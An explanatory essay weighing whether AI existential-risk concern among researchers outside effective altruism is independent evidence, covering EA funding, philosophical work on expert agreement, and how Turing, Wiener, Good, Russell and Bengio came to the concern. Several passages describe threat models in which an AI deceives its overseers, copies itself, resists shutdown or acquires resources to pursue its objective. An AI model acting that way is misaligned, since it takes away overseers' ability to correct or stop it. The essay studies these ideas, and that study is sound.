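# Do AI researchers outside effective altruism independently confirm existential risk from AI?

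## The argument from independent agreement and the criticism it answers

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. People who worry about it think someone might use a powerful AI system to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure. They also worry that an autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown, or that AI might start improving AI faster than humans can follow, until the resulting systems are too capable for their makers to control. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

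Some prominent people put high odds on catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. These are personal judgments, with no record of past cases to check them against, and Axios remarks that inside a lab a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most readers therefore have to decide whom to believe, and it is natural to ask where the belief came from and who paid to spread it.

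Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces it to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members are longtermists, who think preventing existential catastrophes should take priority over short-term causes, and its donors have become major funders of AI safety work. Critics say this money spread the fear of an AI catastrophe. A common reply is that Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, leading Chinese scientists and government bodies developed the same concern without it.

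### The donors and what they spend

The largest EA-linked donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other EA-linked sources include EA Funds, a group of grantmaking pools, and individual donors such as Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Sam Bankman-Fried was another until his crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, told Brownell (2023) that the institute had taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had no affiliation with EA. Brownell's *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian outlet The Logic, names Elon Musk and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin among the institute's significant donors.

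Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. These figures may exclude grants for AI policy, which the category does not name. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends is also $1 billion, according to Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026). Brownell's remark that effective altruists have mostly moved from global health to AI safety therefore does not describe the largest donor's budget.

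Estimates of total funding from the whole circle of donors vary. According to Roytburg, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, put it at more than $1 billion by late 2025. A report from the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, put it at $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the New York Post's presentation of that report deceptive, and the $5.9 billion figure is indeed several times the total of Coefficient Giving's AI figures.

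The timing of EA-linked funding matters more here than its size. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Coefficient Giving committed hundreds of millions from 2024 onwards, too late to have caused his decision or anyone's beliefs in 2023. If EA-linked money did cause the concern, it was the smaller and earlier money.

### The funding criticism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, made an early and influential version of the charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), arguing that EA's ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven philosophies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres told Brownell that their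 adherents share a belief that AI will end in "complete annihilation, or utopia". Brownell followed the grants and found "a coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public of the danger. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations and concludes that they are not a grassroots movement, because so much of their money can be traced to a few donors.

Taken together, the critics argue that a handful of donors funded work on the problem when almost nobody else would. The money went to training programmes, research centres and campaign groups, whose alumni went on to staff AI companies and government offices. On this account, the field already had a literature and a supply of experts by the time the wider world took an interest, and its size made the concern look like expert consensus.

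Much of the evidence for this comes from the donor. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on, when very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about it. As an example of how much a small early grant can achieve, the letter describes $250,000 the organisation gave in 2019 to some students connected with Stanford, who wanted to start a summer programme, as a side project, to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first full cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

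The money reached governments and companies too. In 2022, Open Philanthropy used a fellowship to place a technology adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so warnings from that company's staff do not come from outside effective altruism's circle either.

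All of this could be true even if the donors and everyone they pay are sincere. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that abundant EA money had probably influenced whether junior academics entered the field and what they chose to study. This is one professor's impression, not a measurement, but it describes an ordinary process in which people interested in the problem find jobs and others go elsewhere.

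A cruder version of this criticism has had more publicity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the American public's distrust of AI. He cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Those polls asked about AI in general, though. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, answered in Roytburg's article that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about. The more serious charge concerns researchers.

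### The convergence argument

The usual reply is the convergence argument, so called because it rests on people from different places arriving at one view. AI Governance & Safety Canada, a non-profit that features in Brownell's article, published a rebuttal with a compact statement of it: "If EA never existed, AI safety would still be a growing global concern." In support, AI Governance & Safety Canada's *AIGS’s rebuttal to The Logic’s article “Doom Inc.”* cites the hundreds of AI experts who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk and the 28 nations that recognised potential catastrophic risks from AI. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

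1. If concern about AI existential risk rested on EA-linked funding, people without that funding would seldom share it.
2. Hinton, Bengio, leading Chinese scientists and several government bodies formed their views without that funding.
3. They share the concern.
4. Arguments and evidence explain their agreement better than anything else does.
5. Therefore, concern about AI existential risk rests on argument and not on money.

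The argument depends on who counts as outside effective altruism and what they agree about. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense whose company says it has accepted no philanthropic money, told VentureBeat that American officials were working on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. He said anyone who thinks those officials have not tracked its risks independently is wrong. His testimony is useful evidence of independence, but he was speaking of AI risks in general, which is not enough to count Pentagon officials as agreeing about human extinction. The premise about the best explanation is also open to doubt, because researchers read the same books and listen to one another. Agreement can spread this way without grants, and may involve little fresh examination of the evidence.

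AI Governance & Safety Canada adds that funding to make AI more capable is a hundred times larger than funding to make it safe. If funding alone determined opinions, one would expect this imbalance to have produced optimism. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies spend most of the larger sum on chips and engineers, not on training people to write about extinction.

The group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, received two grants in 2022, of $87,000 and $17,000, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds. L'Allié told Brownell that the grants went to individuals and that small and medium-sized donors fund the organisation. The argument is no weaker because L'Allié makes it, but the grants mean that L'Allié cannot serve as one of its examples.

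### Three conclusions that agreement might support

Defenders of the convergence argument tend to switch between three conclusions without distinguishing them. The first is that money did not cause the concern. The second is that the field's framings do not depend on money. A framing is a field's description of which harms count, what causes them and which remedies fit. The third and strongest conclusion is that the risk is real.

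Whether money caused a concern, whether it shaped how people describe the concern, and whether the concern is correct are separate questions. Suppose a retired engineer, paid by nobody, notices cracks in a dam and begins to worry that it will burst. Some years later, a wealthy family interested in earthquakes funds a dozen studies of how earthquakes break dams and how steel bracing can save them. The engineer reads the studies and from then on describes earthquakes as the danger and bracing as the solution. The company that operates the dam also skips maintenance on the spillway gates, but nobody has funded a study of that, so the engineer never mentions it. Then inspectors drill into the cracks, find that they stop just below the surface, and test the gates, which work. The dam was in no danger. Money did not cause the engineer's concern, but it shaped how the engineer described the problem,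 and the concern was mistaken.

The critics also dispute different conclusions. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claim that money produced the alarm, so unpaid scientists who share the alarm are a relevant answer to them. Gebru's complaint about the research agenda concerns how the problem is framed. Loi and colleagues also object to the framing, because the debate has turned to how to align superintelligence with human values when it could be about which AI systems people want and who should build them. Agreement from scientists without grants, however many there were, would not answer these objections if they had all learned to describe the problem from the same donor-funded literature.

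### Degrees of being outside

"Outside effective altruism" can mean at least four things, and each asks for more distance than the one before:

- The person has received no EA-linked grant.
- The person has no EA affiliation: no membership, no post in an EA organisation, no identification with the movement.
- The person has had no contact with people whose work EA-linked money supports.
- The person has had no exposure to the literature on AI existential risk.

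Whether Bengio counts as outside effective altruism depends on whether the test is affiliation or exposure to the literature. Bengio is outside by affiliation, having denied in a statement to Brownell that he is an effective altruist or is affiliated with either of the two organisations behind the best-known open letters. But Bengio is not outside by exposure, because he has described a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a turning point in becoming aware of the risk, and Russell's research centre receives money from both Open Philanthropy and EA Funds.

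By contrast, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund puts L'Allié inside effective altruism by the most lenient test. But L'Allié became convinced after starting to read about the subject in 2015, seven years before the grants. That reading included *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection with an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book predates Open Philanthropy's work on AI. The grants cannot explain why L'Allié became convinced, though they may help explain how L'Allié could make a career of the subject.

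The strictest test of independence should not be the only one, because it would disqualify scientists for reading the literature on a question before they pronounce on it. They are supposed to do that, and such a rule would leave no experts on anything. People can also read the literature and disagree with it. Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, worked through books by Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, and told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." Still, a researcher who reached the concern without the literature would be stronger evidence than one who got it from there, and anyone making the convergence argument needs to specify which kind they are citing.

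### Why the origin of a belief matters

Even if the critics are right about all the funding, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A tip-off from a jealous competitor, for example, can describe a real fraud. Adelstein makes this point to Roytburg about the donors, arguing that a risk is not disproved because some wealthy people think it is serious. A reader who can follow the technical case for loss of control and test its steps has little need to know who paid for the work.

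Most people rely on testimony about AI risk, so for them the origin of an expert's belief is part of the evidence. If someone has glued a thermometer's needle at 30 degrees, the reading is no reason to think the room is at 30 degrees, although it may be. Similarly, if researchers would have voiced alarm about AI whether or not the danger was real, because their careers depended on it, their alarm is very weak evidence for a layperson, but the danger may still exist.

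The convergence argument is an appeal to testimony. Its defenders say people should take the risk seriously because Hinton and Bengio do, so they cannot dismiss questions about how those two came to their views as a fallacy. Critics, in turn, need grounds for thinking that these particular researchers would have believed something else if donors had put their money elsewhere. Finding a donor somewhere in the history of a belief is not enough, since most research has donors in its history.

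## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

Someone who becomes more concerned about an AI catastrophe after learning that Hinton fears one may then learn that Bengio does too. The convergence argument depends on how much Bengio's view should add to their concern, because in that argument each additional scientist is an additional reason for concern.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A person who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing it from one follower or a thousand. The followers are right as often as the guru is, since they hold the same beliefs, but their agreement adds no evidence because they would have agreed whether or not the guru was right.

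### Goldman's derivation

Call the claim H, the first expert X and the second expert Y. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable it is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves its probability where it was. For X's belief alone, the ratio is:

P(X believes H, given H) ÷ P(X believes H, given not-H)

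Now suppose that Y believes H as well. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The ratio for the two beliefs together is therefore X's ratio multiplied by this factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

This factor measures all the support that Y's agreement adds. A blind follower believes H whenever X does, so both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

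Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a layperson starts out thinking a claim is 20% likely, and X believes claims of this kind with probability 0.6 if they are true and 0.2 if they are false, so X's ratio is 3. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true and 800 false, and X would believe 120 of the true ones and 160 of the false ones. X would believe 280 claims in total, of which 120, or 43%, would be true. The table adds three versions of Y.

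| Second expert | Agrees with X on true claims | Agrees with X on false claims | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim if both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 72 of 120 (0.6) | 32 of 160 (0.2) | 9 | 69% |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 96 of 120 (0.8) | 128 of 160 (0.8) | 3 | 43% |
| Partly critical reader | 96 of 120 (0.8) | 64 of 160 (0.4) | 6 | 60% |

The partly critical reader got the idea from X and usually goes along with it, yet this reader's agreement still raises the probability from 43% to 60%. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when it draws on someone else's work, but it is still evidence. The reader and the reflector are equally likely to accept a true claim and differ only in how often they accept false ones. That difference is hard to observe in a researcher who has accepted just one claim about AI, when nobody knows yet whether that claim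 is true.

Disagreement should be weighed the same way. If the partly critical reader had rejected the claim, its probability would have fallen back to 20%, whereas a reflector's rejection would have left it at 43%. So anyone who counts Bengio's acceptance of the risk literature as a critical reader's judgment should be ready to count Sutton's rejection of it the same way. The calculation also assumes that the public would have heard about Y either way, which is doubtful when journalists and the organizers of open letters choose whom to feature.

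Goldman describes two ways in which Y can be at least partly independent of X. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. A researcher who came to worry about AI by reading other people's books could still be partly independent in the second way.

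The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that we presume experts are independent until someone shows otherwise. Goldman rejected this because two people in the same field so often take their views from a third, even when neither influences the other. He also worries about biases shared across a whole field, such as a habit of overstating evidence to outsiders to attract funding. A bias of that kind would make X and Y more likely to believe false claims, and to believe the same ones.

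### Good judges of experts

The philosopher David Coady objects that a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt recount his example of a weather forecaster in their overview of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record trust the forecast, a newcomer has some reason to trust it too. Those people might be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, which Coady calls meta-expertise. Coady thinks Goldman went wrong by holding the layperson's opinion of X fixed, because learning that Y has chosen to follow X can make it rational to think better of X.

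Suppose, in the earlier example, that the layperson thinks X is equally likely to have the skill described above or to be guessing, which would mean believing 40% of claims whether they are true or false. X's opinion would then raise the probability of the claim from 20% to only 29%. If Y is a good judge of experts, and Y's choice of X persuades the layperson that X has the skill, the probability rises to 43%, even though Y has given the claim itself no thought. More judges like Y could not raise it further, because 43% is already the probability for someone certain of X's skill. So followers can add some support, as Coady says, but only up to a limit, as Goldman says.

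Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their conclusion from a few colleagues, they know the field well enough to tell which colleagues to believe, so a layperson should still give weight to the majority. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI. Machine-learning researchers can tell which colleagues understand neural networks, but it is much less clear whether they can tell who is good at foreseeing human extinction, since nobody has a record of such forecasts for them to inspect.

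### Copying a conclusion and checking an argument

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that relying on someone is not the same as parroting them. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates this with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three neighbours who are equally good at logic. Anna answered "not-p", while Beth and Chad answered "p". The two-to-one majority favours "p" until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth.

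For Lackey, it would matter how Chad copied. If Chad checked Beth's answer for mistakes before accepting it, her answer has passed a check that Anna's has not, so the student should prefer Beth's. If Chad only considered whether Beth was good at logic, the student has a little more evidence of Beth's reliability than of Anna's, which is Coady's point again. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous, meaning that the person assesses the source, watches for reasons to doubt it and compares its claims with what they already know. Someone who does none of this is not forming opinions rationally, and Lackey would not rank that person as Beth's equal to begin with.

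An outsider can therefore learn much about an argument from an expert's agreement only if the expert checked the argument instead of copying its conclusion. In one of Barnett's versions of the exam, Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake in Beth's answer if there is one. If Beth is right five times out of six (83%) and Chad never spoils a correct answer, the answers they agree on will be right ten times out of eleven (91%).

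Chad's check adds evidence only if it could have failed. If he rereads every stolen answer and never changes one, the rereading adds nothing. Barnett also considers a case in which Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing. He asks how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have accepted anything, his agreement is very little evidence that the argument is good.

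The same questions apply to a computer scientist who became worried after reading Russell's book. Expertise in neural networks should help them judge whether training could give a system goals its makers never intended, but it helps less in judging whether that system could overpower governments. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for some steps of the argument than for others, and the conclusion about extinction depends on every step.

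Some readers of the AI risk literature, such as Sutton, reject its case, but this does not show that its readers can tell good arguments from bad ones. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it comes up six, in which case Chad writes the opposite. Nobody could be certain beforehand what Chad would write, yet Chad's answer adds no information for anyone who has seen Beth's. If temperament or career prospects decided which researchers found the case for AI risk convincing, their split verdicts would be no more informative than the die.

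### Whether the agreement was predictable

Barnett's own proposal is a test to apply before learning what the experts concluded. If knowing one person's opinion would let someone predict another's with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing to the first. Otherwise, it may add something. This test fits much of what Lackey noticed. An outsider who does not know how Chad's check will turn out cannot be sure that Chad will agree with Beth, so Chad's opinion is not completely dependent on Beth's.

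The test matters most when nobody copies anyone. Suppose Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people go by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. One of the methods has failed on this chicken, and the number of people using each is no evidence of which. Even if the millions never met and each discovered the method alone, anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted all the others.

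This is a problem for a simple version of the convergence argument, which automatically counts a Chinese scientist who has never met a donor as independent evidence. Suppose that scientist's worry rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. If Yudkowsky's worry rests on the same thesis and the thesis is wrong, both are wrong, wherever they live and whoever pays them. The scientist's agreement would still be worth something, because real researchers, unlike Barnett's chicken-sexers, can misapply a method. A second person who works through the argument gives some assurance that the first made no mistake, though this is less support than a separate line of reasoning would give.

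Predictable agreement can still be evidence. Two people who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time because they are both good at it. Barnett therefore counts two opinions as completely independent if, given the truth, learning one does not change the probability of the other. When two people with this accuracy and independence agree, the probability that they are right rises from 83% to 96%. Students with the same teacher usually don't meet this standard, even if they never copy, because they tend to make mistakes on whatever the teacher explained badly. AI researchers who learned their field from the same people may similarly share blind spots.

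Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be between independent people. This happens when experts have strengths in different areas, so they rarely make the same mistake, or when the people who agree are contrarians who look for chances to disagree. If a machine-learning researcher and a military planner both feared losing control of AI, their agreement might be stronger evidence than agreement between two machine-learning researchers. Agreement between rival governments might be stronger still, provided that they had examined the matter and meant the same thing.

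### Miller's conditions for a consensus

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks Goldman puts too much weight on independence between individuals. Scientists divide up their work, argue and rely on one another's results, and their shared conclusions often deserve more trust because of it. Miller asks what best explains the agreement of the group as a whole. It could be knowledge, but it could also be luck, a shared bias or a decision to speak with one voice. In 1956, for instance, leading geneticists signed a US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid their serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

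Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement when its members share standards, varied lines of evidence seem to support their view, and the group is socially diverse. A consensus can meet these conditions to varying degrees. If it fails them, the view may still be true and its supporters may still have good reasons for it, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe it.

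A few dissenters do not prevent a consensus in Miller's sense. Scientists agree that HIV causes AIDS, although a handful on the margins of the field deny it. AI researchers have not reached such a consensus on existential risk, since Sutton, who dissents, is not a marginal figure. Miller's conditions can still help assess the agreement among researchers who share the concern.

**Shared standards.** Group members must use their key terms in the same way and accept the same kinds of evidence. They can still disagree about deeper interpretation, as physicists do about quantum mechanics while using the same mathematics. Miller contrasts this with a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, where participants could agree partly because they read phrases such as "women's empowerment" differently. For AI, people who warn of catastrophe would need to have the same outcome in mind and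 roughly agree on what would count as evidence for or against it. When 28 nations recognise "potential catastrophic risks", some may be thinking of terrorists with AI-designed pathogens and others of systems that escape human control. Their agreement would then support a vaguer claim than that AI poses an existential risk.

Miller wants a consensus whose members do not ignore or suppress contrary evidence, and whose support comes from techniques with different background assumptions. If two microscopes of different design show the same pattern in a sample, for example, the pattern is probably not a product of either instrument. AI risk opinion would meet Miller's condition if theoretical arguments, experiments on existing models and the record of real incidents all independently pointed to the same danger. These lines of evidence would be less independent if researchers designed the experiments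 with the theory in mind and then used the theory to interpret ambiguous results.

**Social diversity.** Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies and chemical analyses both support it, and nobody can find a bad assumption that they share. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all the research. The evidence is the same, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Concern about AI should likewise extend well beyond people with EA-linked funding, to university scientists without such grants, government analysts and people who would lose money or standing if the worry were right. Miller also wants diversity of background and outlook because it guards against influences that nobody has thought of, as randomisation does in medical trials.

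Jacob Stegenga, whose view Miller describes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, disputes this last condition. He holds that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can make agreement count as evidence without social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to keep individual judgments in check. Such methods are easier to find in medicine, although even there experts disagree about how to rank different kinds of study. AI researchers have no settled way to weigh an abstract argument about future AI against an experiment on a present-day model, so it is harder to assess their agreement without considering who they are.

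Even a diverse group of experts can agree on a mistake, because different influences can push people towards the same one. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. Miller attributes the error's persistence to several separate causes. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from a chronic illness than from one that a single course of antibiotics would cure. A concern about AI shared by academics, companies and governments could be mistaken in the same way if each group had its own reason to raise it.

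## How individual researchers came to the concern

How much weight to give Bengio's agreement with Hinton depends on whether each of them studied AI systems for himself, worked through someone else's argument or listened to colleagues before speaking out. Both have publicly described how they came to the concern, as has Russell, whose book Bengio read. All three accepted an argument that predates their careers.

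### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that machines would eventually take control. Russell (2019) recounts in *Human Compatible* that Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. Turing said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he considered switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel humbled even if that worked. He gave no reason why the machines would seek control, and referred instead to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel in which a country has banned machines after a civil war over them.

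Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reasoned from an actual learning program that by 1959 could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he took this as evidence that machines can go beyond what their makers put into them, and that this makes them dangerous (Wiener, 1960). A fast machine may finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing, so people would not know in time that they should turn it off. It may also have the wrong purpose. A bottle factory run only to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learns from war games with badly chosen rules could win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener concluded that people must be sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".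 He also doubted that anything could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

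Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat presents this as a late reversal, but Good had already said in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race".

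EA-linked money cannot explain these warnings, since all three men had died by the time Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. The warnings refute the crudest version of the funding criticism, that donors invented the idea, but they don't answer the more careful criticism that donors turned an old minority view into a profession.

The three warnings are not fully independent of one another either. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler. Good worked with Turing to break German codes during the war, and Barrat reports that they talked about intelligent machines between games of chess. But Good also had a separate source. He later said that studying artificial neural networks, which he had assessed for IBM, moved him to write the 1965 paper.

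Selection also affects this evidence, because later writers looked for eminent forerunners and had no reason to quote the many computer scientists who foresaw no such risk. Russell calls Wiener's paper a rare exception to the optimism of its time, and Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the problem of control outside science fiction. The three cases show that able people could reach the concern without a donor, but they are not evidence that able people usually did.

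Views inside and outside effective altruism draw on some of the same earlier work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. Russell quotes the same passage in *Human Compatible*. If Good was wrong about the explosion, both works repeat his mistake.

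Wiener's influence is harder to trace. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky created, described being struck by how strongly parts of the 1960 article overlapped with the forum's discussions. Someone who had learned the ideas from Wiener would probably not have been surprised, so the reaction suggests that at least some of the overlap is rediscovery, though it is only one reader's.

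### Stuart Russell

Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, traces his interest to a campus novel. In David Lodge's *Small World*, a young scholar confuses a panel of famous literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell realised that one could similarly ask AI researchers what would follow if they succeeded. He and Peter Norvig used this question as the title of the last section of their textbook in 1995. They mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

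Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most of them were outside mainstream AI research. By 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried the idea on an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and contrasted the likely panic with the indifference to superintelligent AI. The following April he made the case in a *Huffington Post* film review he wrote with the physicists Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. He writes that he was then publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

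Russell committed himself a year before Open Philanthropy began funding the field. It is less clear what convinced him between 2010 and 2013, because he names no book, person or experiment in his account. He knew by then that outsiders were worried, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both published on the subject. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had also started to produce dramatic results around 2011, though Russell does not say that this changed his mind. He had come to the question on his own decades before any grant, but his account is not detailed enough to tell how far he reached his answer independently.

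The argument he published in 2019 runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers build AI systems to achieve whatever objective people give them.
2. People cannot state everything they care about, and a powerful system will often push the things they left out to an extreme.
3. A system with almost any objective has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money and computing power, since these help it to achieve the objective.
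4. A system more capable than people, with an objective that conflicts with theirs, would therefore resist correction and get its way.

To illustrate the second step, Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run millions of drug trials at once. For the third step, he points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off. A robot intelligent enough to see this has a reason to prevent it, even without a survival instinct. This is instrumental convergence, and it supplies the motive missing from Turing's lecture.

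Most parts of the case Russell made in 2019 have a named source. He credits Wiener with seeing that people cannot define their purposes completely, and he answers Turing's suggestion about switching off the power. He takes the intelligence explosion from Good but grants that each improvement might be harder than the last, so the process might peter out. He also uses Bostrom's term for a sudden explosion, "hard takeoff", and a story of gradual takeover from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Russell was a mainstream AI researcher, but he drew openly on people from the circle that critics have in mind.

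Observation of existing AI plays a smaller part. Russell's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He argues that it learned to make users more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so more likely to click on what it shows them. He concedes in an endnote that a simple learning algorithm may not have this effect unless it operates within a larger testing system. The example shows how a badly chosen objective could do damage, but it is not evidence that a machine would resist shutdown.

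### *Human Compatible* as a channel

Russell hoped to convince specialists to rethink their assumptions, and some of them say he did. Judea Pearl, who helped bring probability into AI, writes in an endorsement in the Penguin edition of *Human Compatible* that the book "made me a convert". On the same pages, Bengio calls it essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. Pearl and Bengio were readers who took Russell's argument seriously, so the three should not be counted as separate discoveries of the danger.

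Those readers' agreement still adds some evidence if they would have rejected a bad argument. Pearl was well placed to find technical mistakes. But his endorsement also contrasts Russell, as a leading authority, with "outside alarmists and futurists", which suggests that he considered who was making the argument as well as the argument itself. Publishers do not print unconvinced readers' opinions, so a book's cover doesn't show how often the argument fails to persuade.

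Russell had cited Bostrom and Tegmark, and once *Human Compatible* appeared, readers who already agreed with Bostrom could cite Russell. In the book, Russell quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, recalling that people around 2007 responded to talk of AI risk by telling him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. A few months after the book's publication, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Each step was reasonable, but a newcomer who met all these endorsements at once could easily mistake them for independent ones.

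### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio read Russell's 2019 book as a preprint. Brownell describes it as a turning point in his awareness of the risk. Bengio's own account, in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is more guarded. He says the book increased his awareness and that he understood the argument intellectually, but that it did not change his belief that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy large benefits long before then. He was glad that some people worked on safety, and he continued his own research.

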